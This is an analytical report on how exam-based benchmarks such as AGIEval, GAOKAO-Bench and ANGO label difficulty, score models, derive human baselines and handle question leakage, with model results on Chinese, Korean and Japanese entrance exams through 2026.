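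*MalAlgoQA* (2024) tested models on a different task, identifying the faulty reasoning behind a wrong answer in school mathematics and reading. Performance again generally fell at higher grades, including for GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B, although LLaMA3-70B did unusually well on grade 8 reading.

These results suggest that high-school questions are usually harder for models than primary-school ones when both are in plain text. The clearest exceptions involve pictures. Young children's worksheets often have pictures to count or compare, which is easy for the children but was hard for these models.

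### ANGO's criticism and its alternative

*ANGO* (2024), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of the same name, criticises how exam benchmarks use subject and school stage. A single question may require skills from several subjects, and each subject covers many skills. Questions in the same subject and school grade can also vary greatly in difficulty.

E-EVAL's sample questions show that two questions with the same school-level label can differ in difficulty. One high-school mathematics question asks how many ways there are to get from the first floor to the fourth in a four-storey building with two staircases on every floor. The answer is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which many primary-school pupils could work out. Another high-school question is about logarithms, and few people could answer it without having studied them.

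Exams with the same label can also differ in difficulty from year to year. According to *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark of Polish national exams, students' results in high-school physics fell from 44 in 2015 to 34 in 2020. Models' scores on the same exams also dropped, from a peak of 71.84 on the 2016 paper to 35.87 on the 2019 one. Weaker students could explain the first decline, but a model doesn't get worse at physics between two papers, so the questions must have become harder for models.

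*ANGO* proposes replacing subjects with 171 "keypoints", arranged in a four-level tree. One branch runs from language comprehension to reading, then to main-idea questions, and finally to particular clues such as contrast or cause and effect. Each question has one to six keypoints. A developer can then see that a model struggles with, for example, problems about trains crossing bridges, rather than only that it is weak at mathematics.

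Instead of school stages, it proposes nine difficulty levels based on a score that combines the marks a question carried in the exam, the share of people who answered it correctly, and the average accuracy on questions with the same keypoints. All the questions come from the aptitude test in China's civil service exam, including official and mock papers from 2008 to 2023.

| ANGO level | Questions tested | People (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
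|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 193 | 88.9 | 80.8 |
| 4 | 470 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| 5 | 561 | 60.4 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 306 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| 7 | 236 | 27.6 | 34.3 |

The fall in the people's scores is expected, since their accuracy helped to set the levels. GPT-4's scores are a better test of the levels, and they fall steadily too. *ANGO*'s results don't support its conclusion that models usually do well on very difficult questions compared with people. At level 7, GPT-4 was the only one of 19 models to beat the people. The others scored 26.3% or less, about what guessing among four options would give.

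The scale has nine levels, but the test had no questions at levels 1, 8 or 9 and only two at level 2, so in practice there were five. The levels also describe difficulty only for people who take or practise for the civil service exam.

ANGO includes the general-knowledge questions that AGIEval left out of its civil service set. People answered 46.3% of these correctly and GPT-4 answered 58.9%. On questions about a long passage or set of data, people scored 69.1% and GPT-4 scored 45.4%. Even in early 2024, GPT-4 was ahead of these exam-takers on facts but well behind them at working through unfamiliar material, a difference that a single school-stage label would not have shown.

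### The case for using school stage

One advantage of labeling questions by school stage is that it takes far less work than measuring their difficulty. Huang and colleagues could label all 13,948 questions in C-Eval by recording where each came from. To estimate within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, the share of adults who can answer one question, a researcher needs about 385 randomly chosen adults. Doing this for all of C-Eval would take about 5.4 million answers.

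Stage labels are also public and easy to check, since anyone can compare a question with the curriculum. ANGO's difficulty scores depend on a formula and on records of people's answers. A parent who reads that a model scored 90% on middle-school physics will have a fair idea of what that means, but would need to know who took the test to understand a score on "Level 5" questions. For a company that wants to build a tutor for twelve-year-olds, the school stage may be what matters.

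A stage label is useful for comparisons with ordinary people mainly because it shows who was taught the material. China's nine years of compulsory education cover primary and middle school, so most younger adults there will have been taught middle-school topics. Far fewer will have studied for the tax accountants' exam. But the label doesn't show how much adults have forgotten since leaving school.

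Measuring difficulty also takes much less work when an education system already publishes its results. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) uses officially released science, mathematics and Japanese questions from Japan's national assessment of middle-school pupils. For each question, it includes the distribution of answers from about 900,000 pupils across the country. Middle school is compulsory in Japan, so these pupils are much closer to a cross-section of their generation than gaokao candidates are. Researchers have also used difficulty figures from the SAT and from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam.

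None of these figures covers older adults. A benchmark's builders could keep the stage label for the whole set and measure difficulty among these adults for only a sample of 300 questions. If each volunteer answered 30 of these, about 3,850 randomly chosen adults would be enough to give every sampled question its 385 answers.

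## How answers become scores, and where the human scores come from

Once researchers have a set of questions, they must decide how to put each one to the model, what counts as a correct answer and how to add up the results. These decisions can move a model's score from below the human score to well above it. The human scores need checking too. AGIEval reports a human average of 67 and a top human score of 91. Some of the figures behind those numbers come from exam candidates, others from three postgraduates, and one from a single student who dislikes mathematics.

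### From scoring rates to a gaokao total

For each subject, Zhang and colleagues work out one scoring rate for objective questions and one for subjective questions. They then multiply each rate by the marks that such questions carry in the gaokao and add up the results for the six subjects in a stream:

total = sum over subjects of (R_obj × M_obj + R_subj × M_subj)

Multiplying the scoring rate, R, by the number of marks available, M, gives the model's marks for each type of question. In science-stream mathematics, objective questions carry 60 marks and subjective questions 90. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, had a scoring rate of 54.5% on the objective questions and 24.6% on the subjective ones. It therefore earned 0.545 × 60 = 32.7 marks and 0.246 × 90 = 22.1 marks, or 54.8 out of 150. Repeating this for the other subjects and adding the results gives the model's total.

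| Subject | Objective | Subjective | Converted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 52.1% of 45 | 50.3% of 105 | 76.3 of 150 |
| English | 93.2% of 105 | 87.6% of 45 | 137.3 of 150 |
| Mathematics | 54.5% of 60 | 24.6% of 90 | 54.8 of 150 |
| Physics | 50.8% of 44 | 47.1% of 66 | 53.4 of 110 |
| Chemistry | 43.6% of 50 | 28.5% of 50 | 36.1 of 100 |
| Biology | 83.0% of 27 | 85.6% of 63 | 76.3 of 90 |
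| Total | | | 434 of 750 |

English accounts for almost a third of the total. The same model scores 480 in the humanities stream, where politics, history and geography replace the three sciences.

The conversion keeps each subject's weight but can give a few questions a lot of influence. One lucky or unlucky answer among the nine open-ended chemistry questions matters about as much as fourteen multiple-choice answers.

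GPT-4's score of 434 is based on scoring rates that pool questions from thirteen years and leave out those with pictures, so nobody has ever sat the same exam. Zhang and colleagues call the models' totals "competitive" but give no candidates' scores for comparison, so readers have to rely on their own sense of what a gaokao total means.

### Marking by teachers and by GPT-4-turbo

A program marks the objective questions by looking for the answer in a set place in the model's reply. A model can lose marks for a correct answer if its reply doesn't follow the required format. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately because they consider following instructions as important as knowledge.

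Two teachers mark each subjective answer, looking at the reasoning as well as the result, and the final mark is the average of the two. This is expensive, so the team also tried GPT-4-turbo as a marker. They prompted it to act as a high-school teacher and gave it the question, the official answer and explanation, the marks available, the answer to mark, and a marking guide in which teachers had divided the official answer into scoring points. The model writes out its reasons and then gives a mark.

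The team compared the teachers' scores with GPT-4-turbo's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two markers rank all the answers in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.825 to 0.864 across the five models tested. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, was 0.71 for GPT-4-0613's answers. Ignoring ties, this means that the teachers and GPT-4-turbo agreed on which of two answers was better about 85% of the time. The marking guide raised the Spearman correlation for GPT-4-0613's answers only a little, from 0.820 to 0.854.

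These correlations are high, but they can't show whether a marker is too generous. A marker who gave every answer two more marks than the teachers did would still correlate perfectly with them. The total scores are better evidence of generosity.

| Model | Science, teachers | Science, GPT-4-turbo | Humanities, teachers | Humanities, GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 434 | 428 | 480 | 523 |
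| GPT-4-0314 | 447 | 440 | 485 | 535 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 300 | 314 | 368 | 408 |
| ERNIE-Bot (Baidu) | 333 | 348 | 397 | 436 |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo (Baidu) | 274 | 262 | 306 | 328 |

GPT-4-turbo gave every model a higher humanities total than the teachers did. Zhang and colleagues describe the deviation as around 5% of the total score, but this understates the difference in grading because the total includes objective questions, whose marks are the same under both methods. The teachers gave GPT-4-0613 about 215 of the 400 subjective marks in the humanities stream, and GPT-4-turbo gave it 43 more, an increase of about 20%.

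Chinese and English count towards both streams, and the science totals hardly changed, so the extra generosity must come mostly from the subjects that differ, probably politics, history and geography. Zhang and colleagues suggest that science answers have clearer marking criteria, while a humanities marker has to judge whether a candidate's wording means the same as a scoring point.

These scores show little sign that GPT-4-turbo favours models from its own family. It gave ERNIE-Bot, a rival company's model, 39 more marks in the humanities than the teachers did, an increase of about 19% over their marks for its answers to subjective questions.

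Both methods put the five models in the same order, so GPT-4-turbo's marks are good enough for ranking models this far apart. They are less suitable for comparing a model with gaokao candidates, who compete for places by total score, so 43 marks could matter a great deal to them. Human marking is also uncertain because teachers disagree about the models' answers, and averaging two marks hides the disagreement.

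### Accuracy and exact match in AGIEval

AGIEval has no subjective questions, so its scoring is simpler. For multiple-choice questions, Zhong and colleagues report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. For fill-in-the-blank questions, they use exact match, which requires the model's answer to be identical to the official one.

Exact-match scoring needs rules for which answers count as the same. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which introduced the competition problems that AGIEval reuses, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignores spaces and missing units, and accepts the factors of 4(x + 1)(x − 1) in either order. It gives no credit for the steps leading to the answer.

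GPT-4 scored 47.0% on AGIEval's multiple-choice gaokao mathematics questions but only 16.1% on the fill-in-the-blank ones. Guessing explains only part of the gap, and the rest may come from harder questions or strict exact-match scoring.

AGIEval's overall average gives each row of its results table equal weight, so the 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions count as much as 1,000 questions on legal knowledge. The table has 21 rows for 20 tasks, because SAT English appears a second time with the reading passages removed.

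### The effect of asking for reasoning first

Zhong and colleagues tested each model in four ways, asking for an answer either directly or after some reasoning, with and without worked examples in the prompt. For reasoning without examples, they first gave the model the question and told it to think step by step. They then gave it the question again with its explanation and asked for the answer.

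On SAT mathematics, this raised GPT-4's score on the same questions from 64.6% to 95.0%. AGIEval puts the average person at 66 on this test, slightly above GPT-4's first score and far below its second.

| GPT-4's score (%) | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Examples, direct answer | Examples, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 64.6 | 95.0 | 71.8 | 89.6 |
| GRE and GMAT algebra | 40.6 | 73.2 | 50.8 | 74.0 |
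| Competition mathematics | 35.7 | 47.7 | 15.1 | 25.3 |
| Civil service logic, in English | 49.3 | 57.8 | 63.9 | 62.7 |
| Civil service logic, in Chinese | 58.8 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 53.3 | 44.7 | 61.4 | 51.6 |
| SAT English without passages | 51.0 | 25.2 | 63.6 | 62.6 |

Reasoning helped most in the English-language mathematics tests. It lowered GPT-4's score in gaokao Chinese by about nine points, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead models to a wrong answer. The logic questions are the same in English and Chinese, but reasoning without examples helped only in English.

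The strangest result is on SAT English without the passages, where GPT-4 still got about half the questions right when it answered directly. Perhaps some options are implausible enough to rule out, or the model had seen the passages in training. When it reasoned first, its score fell to 25.2%, about what guessing among four options would give.

Prompts that let the model reason before answering give a fairer comparison with people in mathematics, because candidates can work on paper before choosing an answer. A benchmark score is incomplete without its prompting method. AGIEval reports that GPT-4 beats the average person at competition mathematics, but the model's score exceeds the human average of 40 under only one of the four methods.

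### CircularEval

Multiple-choice scores also include some luck. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, introduced a stricter rule called CircularEval. The model answers a four-option question four times, with the options shifted one place each time, and gets credit only if it picks the correct option every time.

One of its examples asks how many apples are in a picture. The correct answer, 4, is option A in the first version, D in the second, C in the third and B in the fourth. The model chose A, D, B and B. It was right three times out of four, but under CircularEval it fails the question.

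A model that guesses at random, independently each time, has a 1/4 chance of being right on each version, so its chance of being right on all four is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. A model that always picks option A is right on exactly one of the four versions, so it scores zero.

CircularEval doesn't remove every kind of guess. A model that always picks the longest option will pick the same one in all four versions of a question. If the longest option is correct a quarter of the time, the model still scores 25%.

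The rule also lowers the scores of models that are usually right. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, it passes all four only 66% of the time. At 98%, it passes 92% of the time.

In *MMBench*'s tests, OpenFlamingo v2's score fell from 36.7% to 2.6% under CircularEval, so nearly all its original score must have come from luck or a preference for certain answer positions. GPT-4V's score fell by 10.8 points to 74.3%. CircularEval can also widen the gaps between models. Two sizes of LLaVA-v1.5 were 2.1 points apart under ordinary scoring and 4.7 points apart under CircularEval.

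Rotating the answer options can also lower scores on text questions. *MedBench* (2024), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that three models failed completely when it rotated the options, while ChatGPT held up and stayed in first place. *FoundaBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used CircularEval to test seven models on Chinese school subjects and common sense. All seven lost points, and models with lower accuracy tended to lose more (correlation −0.47).

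Li and colleagues conclude that the weaker models were guessing more. Guessing is probably part of the explanation, but a model that half knows the material would also lose more points than one that knows it well. In the example above, the 90% model loses 24 points and the 98% model only 6, although neither is guessing blindly.

CircularEval requires up to four times as many answers, although testers can stop after the first mistake. It may not be worth the extra work for ranking models, since *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found broadly the same order with and without it. Researchers still use it, as *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) does for MMBench.

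Scoring a model across every rotation of the answer options is a poor basis for comparison with people, unless the people also face every rotation. Exam candidates see each question once, and a lucky guess earns them full marks for that question. AGIEval reports ordinary accuracy, which is closer to how people's multiple-choice exams are marked.

### Human scores taken from whole exams

Zhong and colleagues describe AGIEval's human figures as the average score of all test-takers and the score of the top 1%, or the top 10% for the lawyers' exam. This is roughly true of the gaokao, SAT, LSAT, GRE and GMAT figures, which are the scores of the median candidate and the top 1%, rescaled so that full marks equal 100.

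One problem with AGIEval's human scores is that they are for a whole exam or paper, while most of its tasks cover only part of one. All three LSAT tasks have the same human figures, 56 and 91, as if candidates found logical reasoning, reading and analytical puzzles equally hard. The human average for SAT English is 66 both with and without the passages, though real candidates always have the passages and would surely score lower without them.

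More relevant human scores existed for at least one part of the LSAT. *AR-LSAT* (2021) gave nearly 100 analytical reasoning questions to ten undergraduates in literature, commerce and law who had not trained for the test, and they averaged 59.7%. *From LSAT* (2021), which appears to be one of AGIEval's sources for LSAT questions, repeats this figure. The average happens to be close to 56, but it comes from people answering analytical reasoning questions.

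The human scores for the gaokao cover the essays, proofs and worked solutions that AGIEval leaves out. In mathematics, AGIEval lists the same human score, 73, for both the multiple-choice and the fill-in-the-blank questions. Median candidates probably score higher than that on the multiple-choice questions, where they can guess.

The second difficulty is that exam marks aren't always percentages of correct answers. Scores on each section of the SAT run from 200 to 800, so dividing by the maximum would give even the lowest possible score 25%. *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* reports a mean verbal score of 504 in 2002, which is 63% of 800. But *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* puts the average college-bound student at about 57% on the verbal questions themselves.

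The GRE has a higher minimum score, with each section scored from 130 to 170. A score of 150 is halfway up the scale, but dividing it by 170 gives 88%. AGIEval's average of 85 for its GRE and GMAT questions is therefore hard to interpret. The average also comes from candidates who never saw most of these questions, because *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, the source of these questions, obtained about two-thirds of its full dataset from paid online workers.

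Mixing the two kinds of percentage can reverse a result. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4 on SAT mathematics, with 87.04% against 87.5%. But GPT-4o's figure is the share of questions it answered correctly, 47 of 54, while GPT-4's is a scaled score of 700 out of 800. We can't tell from these numbers which model was better.

### Human scores taken from earlier papers

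AGIEval takes its human figures for competition mathematics, civil service logic and Chinese law from the papers that introduced the datasets. None of these figures measures how the average or top candidate performs in the exam.

**Competition mathematics (average 40, top 90).** *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* gave six university students an hour to solve 20 problems, calculating by hand. A student who doesn't like mathematics solved 8 (40%), one who was ambivalent solved 13, and two who like it solved 14 and 15. A veteran of American mathematics competitions and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each solved 18 (90%).

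AGIEval's "average" of 40 is the score of the student who doesn't like mathematics. The mean for all six students is 14.3 out of 20, or 72%. Even as an estimate of that one student's ability, 40% is rough, because the standard error on 20 problems is about 11 points. The "top" score of 90 belongs to the gold medallist, who made only small arithmetic mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested three postgraduate students on 500 civil service logic questions from LogiQA. The students averaged 86% in English and 88% in Chinese, with top scores of 95% and 96%. They are probably not typical civil service candidates, and three people are too few to say much about any larger group.

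For the "top" figures, Liu and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least one of the three students answered it correctly, so these figures aren't any one student's score. This is nearly the opposite of CircularEval, which counts a question as wrong after a single mistake. If the students' mistakes in English had been independent, at least one of them would have been right 99.7% of the time. The actual figure was 95%, so all three missed about one question in twenty, because those questions were unusually hard or perhaps because some official answers were wrong.

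AGIEval's human scores for Chinese law (averages of 71 and 58, top scores of 78 and 85) come from JEC-QA, a paper by a different Zhong and colleagues. JEC-QA compared "unskilled" people, who had no legal experience, with "skilled" people in legal professions. AGIEval labels the first group average and the second the top 10%.

| JEC-QA questions | No legal experience | Legal professionals |
|---|---|---|
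| Legal knowledge | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Case analysis | 58.0% | 84.7% |

People with no legal experience could answer 71% of the knowledge questions from an exam that only about a tenth of candidates pass, with the help of reference material. Everyone read the same paragraphs that a search engine had found for the AI systems in the study, 18 for each answer option, drawn from an exam guide and from Chinese law.

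One question asks which items count as property in civil law, and the options include gold teeth, a star in the sky and fish in a pond. Someone who has the definition of property can attempt this reasonably well without any training. In case analysis, which often requires several steps of reasoning, the professionals were 27 points ahead.

Of the people whose scores AGIEval reports, those without legal experience are the closest to ordinary adults. Their scores measure how well they could use legal material, and probably greatly overstate how much law they knew.

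### GPT-4 beside the human scores in 2023

With reasoning first and no examples, GPT-4 averaged 58.4 in AGIEval, against 67 for people. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was below the human average in any useful sense. The 67 combines median exam marks, three postgraduates, people looking up the law and a student who dislikes mathematics. Individual comparisons are more informative, and several of them can be checked against other results. (Current models score far higher, so these results are only a guide to GPT-4 in 2023.)

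For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 whole exams, including any pictures and questions that needed written answers, and scored the answers by each exam's own rules. It then estimated what percentage of test-takers GPT-4 had matched or beaten. The results offer one check that avoids both mixing scales and using one score for every part of an exam.

OpenAI's percentiles support GPT-4's lead over the median SAT candidate, placing it at about the 89th percentile in mathematics and the 93rd in reading and writing. AGIEval's figure for the top 1% of candidates is less reliable. That figure is 94 in mathematics, so GPT-4's 95.0% would put it in the top 1%, which contradicts OpenAI's percentile.

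On the LSAT, GPT-4 scored 80.6% in logical reasoning, 85.1% in reading and 34.4% in analytical reasoning. The human figure of 56 is for the whole exam, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4's 71% on all 1,000 questions. OpenAI's result also puts GPT-4 well above the median, at about the 88th percentile. In analytical reasoning, however, it scored far below the ten undergraduates, who averaged 59.7%.

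In competition mathematics, GPT-4's best score in AGIEval is 47.7%, above that of the student who doesn't like mathematics but well below the six students' mean of 72%. This contradicts the paper's claim that GPT-4 beats the average person. OpenAI's results are mixed, with GPT-4 between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, an American school competition, and between the 45th and 66th on the harder AMC 12. These percentiles are rough because the official ones for 2022 had not yet come out.

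GAOKAO-Bench provides a useful check for the Gaokao subjects. Its converted marks include subjective questions, so they are more comparable to AGIEval's whole-paper human scores than AGIEval's own model scores are.

| Subject | GPT-4 in AGIEval, reasoning first (%) | GPT-4-0613 in GAOKAO-Bench, converted marks (%) | Median candidate in AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.5 | 91.5 | 69 |
| Biology | 71.9 | 84.8 | 68 |
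| Geography | 72.4 | 75.3 | 65 |
| History | 76.5 | 67.1 | 64 |
| Chinese | 44.7 | 50.8 | 65 |
| Physics | 45.5 | 48.6 | 71 |
| Chemistry | 52.2 | 36.1 | 66 |
| Mathematics | 50.7 (multiple choice) | 36.6 (science stream) | 73 |

GPT-4 is on the same side of the median in both benchmarks in all eight subjects. Its lead in history falls from 12 points to 3, which is too small to rely on, and its deficit in mathematics grows from 22 points to 36. A candidate with the median mark in every science-stream subject would total about 516 out of 750, compared with GPT-4's 434. These figures call for some caution because neither benchmark gave the model questions with pictures, and Zhong and colleagues don't say which province or year the candidates' marks come from.

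On the civil service logic questions, GPT-4 scored 58%, far below the three postgraduates' averages of 86% and 88%. The comparison with those students is fair because they answered questions from the same set, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with people who take the civil service exam.

In tests of Chinese law, GPT-4 scored 32% on legal knowledge and 30% on case analysis, while people with no legal experience scored 71% and 58%. These scores aren't comparable because the people had legal texts to consult and GPT-4 had to answer without them.

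The best human figures would come from real candidates answering the same questions as the model. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) moves towards this by collecting logic questions from exams such as the LSAT, the GMAT and the Chinese civil service exam, and including human accuracy rates from statistics compiled after the exams. These rates allow people and models to be compared on the same material without rescaling marks, though the people are still exam candidates rather than the general public.

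## What models have scored since 2023, and whether they had seen the questions

In 2023, two versions of GPT-4 scored 434 and 447 out of 750 on GAOKAO-Bench's science subjects, and 480 and 485 in the humanities. In June 2026, the best models scored 708 on new gaokao papers. Exam questions and answers circulate online, so part of a model's score may come from having seen them in training. This is a serious concern with old papers, but it probably explains little of the improvement on new ones.

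### Scores in 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 was strong in English and weak in mathematics and physics, but other models had different strengths. Zhang and colleagues found that on objective politics questions, ERNIE-Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, earned 86.9% of the marks and the June version of GPT-4 earned 72.5%. In chemistry, ERNIE-Bot earned 66.1% and GPT-4 earned 43.6%. On objective English questions, ERNIE-Bot earned 31.0% and GPT-4 earned 93.2%.

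GPT-4 led ERNIE-Bot by 101 marks in the science stream, but about 84 of those marks came from English, so their totals in the other subjects were close. Smaller models that anyone could download scored much lower. Meta's LLaMA-7b earned 21.1% of the marks on objective questions, no better than guessing.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave the June 2024 gaokao papers in Chinese, mathematics and English to GPT-4o and six openly available models. According to Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions*, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first with 303 marks out of 420, GPT-4o scored 296, and every model failed mathematics. The laboratory's own model, InternLM2, came third.

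### The June 2026 gaokao

The education institute of Yangcheng Evening News, a Guangdong newspaper, ran a much broader test in 2026, described in the newspaper's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). It gave all nine subjects to eight models, from Alibaba, iFlytek, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The institute used the best version on each company's website, with reasoning set to maximum. Every model received the same prompts and had one attempt at each question. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and worked solutions without knowing which model had written them.

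Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first with 708 marks out of 750 in the physics track, which also included chemistry and biology. In the history track, which included politics and geography, only Spark X2 scored above 700. The newspaper says these totals would place a candidate among the top scorers whose results Guangdong keeps private.

The institute had no official copies of the papers, so it pieced the questions together from several online versions and concedes that they may differ in places from the real ones. It couldn't find a complete Guangdong geography paper in time, so it used one from Shandong province that it considered similar. Every model answered the same questions, so these problems matter less for ranking the models than for comparing them with human candidates. Guangdong also adjusts candidates' marks in chemistry, biology, politics and geography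 according to their rank, and the newspaper doesn't mention doing this for the models. But 708 is so high that it would almost certainly still be exceptional without these differences.

Models lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with whether they could solve the problem. Spark X2 earned 15 of the 17 marks for the last mathematics problem and lost the other two for using a symbol from university mathematics. On the essay, worth 60 marks, scores ranged from 53 to 57. The best essay, by Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max, lost one mark for running to 1,228 characters and two for a weak ending and an ordinary theme.

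Other testers reported very different scores. 多鲸's *大模型高考放榜：为什么最能考试的是讯飞星火？* (2026) gives the results of a mathematics test by the Beijing News. 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) tested Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao. 新浪网's *顶级AI“参加”高考，分数能否够上清北* (2026), a personal column, describes tests by two bloggers.

| Tester | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yangcheng Evening News | 8 | Best total 708 of 750 (physics track) |
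| Beijing News | 6 | Best mathematics score 148 of 150 |
| 智东西 | Yuanbao, with unnamed rivals for comparison | Yuanbao 150 of 150 in mathematics, 142 of 150 in Chinese |
| First blogger | 12 | 242 to 256 of 300 in Chinese and mathematics combined |
| Second blogger | 13 | 99 to 144 of 150 in mathematics |

The models and markers differed, which probably explains much of the spread. The column's author also suspects that the second blogger gave the models too little instruction. We therefore can't infer much about what AI can do from a single mathematics score of 99 or 150 unless we know which product the tester used and how.

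We should also be wary of articles that promote a company. iFlytek sells AI to schools, and 多鲸's article moves quickly from Spark's exam scores to the company's educational products. Spark's first places in several tests are evidence of its ability, but a promotional article may leave out tests in which the product did badly.

Yuanbao also used a shortcut to get its perfect mathematics score. In one multiple-choice question, candidates had to divide the numbers 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 into six pairs whose sums increase in equal steps of d, and choose d from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The twelve numbers add up to 108, so if the smallest pair sum is u, then 6u + 15d = 108, or 2u + 5d = 36.

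Yuanbao then tried the options. With d = 6, u would be 3, but the smallest possible sum is 1 + 3 = 4. With d = 8, u would be negative. With d = 2, u would be 13, which is impossible because two odd numbers always have an even sum. That leaves d = 4 and u = 8, and the pairs (3, 5), (1, 11), (3, 13), (5, 15), (7, 17) and (9, 19) work. This is a good exam technique that pupils also use, but it doesn't show that a model could have found d without the options.

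### Entrance exams in Korea and Japan

Soonchunhyang University's computer software department, which has less reason than a company to favour a product, tested models on South Korea's university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). ZDNet Korea published the results on 20 November 2026, one day after the exam, in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026). The newest OpenAI and Google models scored 450 out of 450, and the best Korean model, LG's K-Exaone 2.5, was at least 35 marks behind.

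About 540,000 people took the exam, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *국어 쉬워지고 수학 까다로워* (2026). A week later, 아이뉴스24's *"알려지면 괜한 의심 받을라"* (2026) reported that at least three candidates, or about one in 180,000, had full marks after checking their own answers. The models can't be compared with the average candidate until the official results come out, which is due on 11 December.

The version of a product can matter more than which company made it. In a test by a Korea Times reporter, free ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions, or 70%. The paid model Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 right, and the free version of Perplexity got 71. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, warns that settings and tool use differed, so this was not a controlled ranking. Still, people using free ChatGPT that week would have got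 much worse help with mathematics than OpenAI's perfect score at Soonchunhyang suggested.

In January 2026, the AI company LifePrompt tested ChatGPT on the Common Test, Japan's national university entrance exam. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, including mathematics and chemistry. Its weakest subject was Japanese, at 90%, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

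LifePrompt later tested models on the University of Tokyo's own entrance exams, which are much more selective. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 of 550 in natural sciences, and the best human applicant scored 453. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had not reached the university's minimum passing score.

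Average scores on the 2026 Common Test fell in Japanese, informatics, physics and one of the mathematics papers because these papers were harder than the year before, according to *2026年共通テスト ビジュアルデータ分析* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese educational publisher 旺文社. ChatGPT still scored full marks in informatics and mathematics. About 464,000 people took the test, and Japan had about 1.1 million 18-year-olds that year, so the official averages describe at most 42% of that age group.

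### What new exam papers can show about leakage

A model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. The simplest protection is a new exam. LLMEval's *2024 Gaokao Math*, by a language-technology group at Fudan University, argues that new gaokao papers carry no risk of leakage because examiners write original questions and keep them secret.

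That is nearly right for a model finished before the exam. A model released afterwards may have trained on the questions, so GAOKAO-Eval, a 2024 study, used only models released before the gaokao it tested them on. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. Yangcheng Evening News used the companies' websites but doesn't mention turning search off, and it published its results about two weeks after the exam.

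Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) reports that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek temporarily disabled features such as solving problems from photographs during the exam, to prevent cheating. This made same-day testing harder, because anyone who relied on those features had to wait while candidates and teachers were posting answers online. The Korean test's results came a day after the exam, which left less time for answers to appear online, though one day is enough to publish an answer key.

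New exam papers can also contain reworked old questions. An examiner could change the twelve numbers in the pairing problem, and a model that had learned the method from an older paper would have an advantage. This seems fair when comparing models with candidates, since pupils spend months practising on past papers. It matters more when testing how a model handles problems unlike any in its training data. Wu Kang, a mathematics educator quoted by Yangcheng Evening News, says drilled techniques are becoming less effective in the gaokao, which should reduce this problem.

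Zhang and colleagues compared GAOKAO-Bench's objective questions, from 2010 to 2022, with objective questions from the 2023 gaokao.

| Model | Fall (points) | Score on 2010 to 2022 questions (%) | Score on 2023 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.6 | 71.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 2.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Baichuan2-13b-chat | 2.6 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| Baichuan2-7b-chat | 2.6 | 40.5 | 37.9 |
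| ChatGLM2-6b | 5.8 | 42.7 | 36.9 |
| ChatGLM-6b | 6.7 | 30.8 | 24.1 |

All six models did worse on the newer questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to normal variation in difficulty, and they may be right. If the 2023 papers were slightly harder, every model's score would tend to fall, so the six drops can't be counted as independent signs of leakage. The comparison doesn't include human scoring rates for either set of questions, which would have helped to distinguish leakage from a difference in difficulty.

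The comparison makes it unlikely that GPT-4 got much of its score by remembering the questions. The 2023 questions were new to it, since OpenAI's technical report says most of its training data ended in September 2021. If the two sets were equally difficult, leakage added at most 2.4 points, the whole of the fall, to a score of about 72%. It could have added more only if the 2023 questions were easier, which would have hidden part of its effect.

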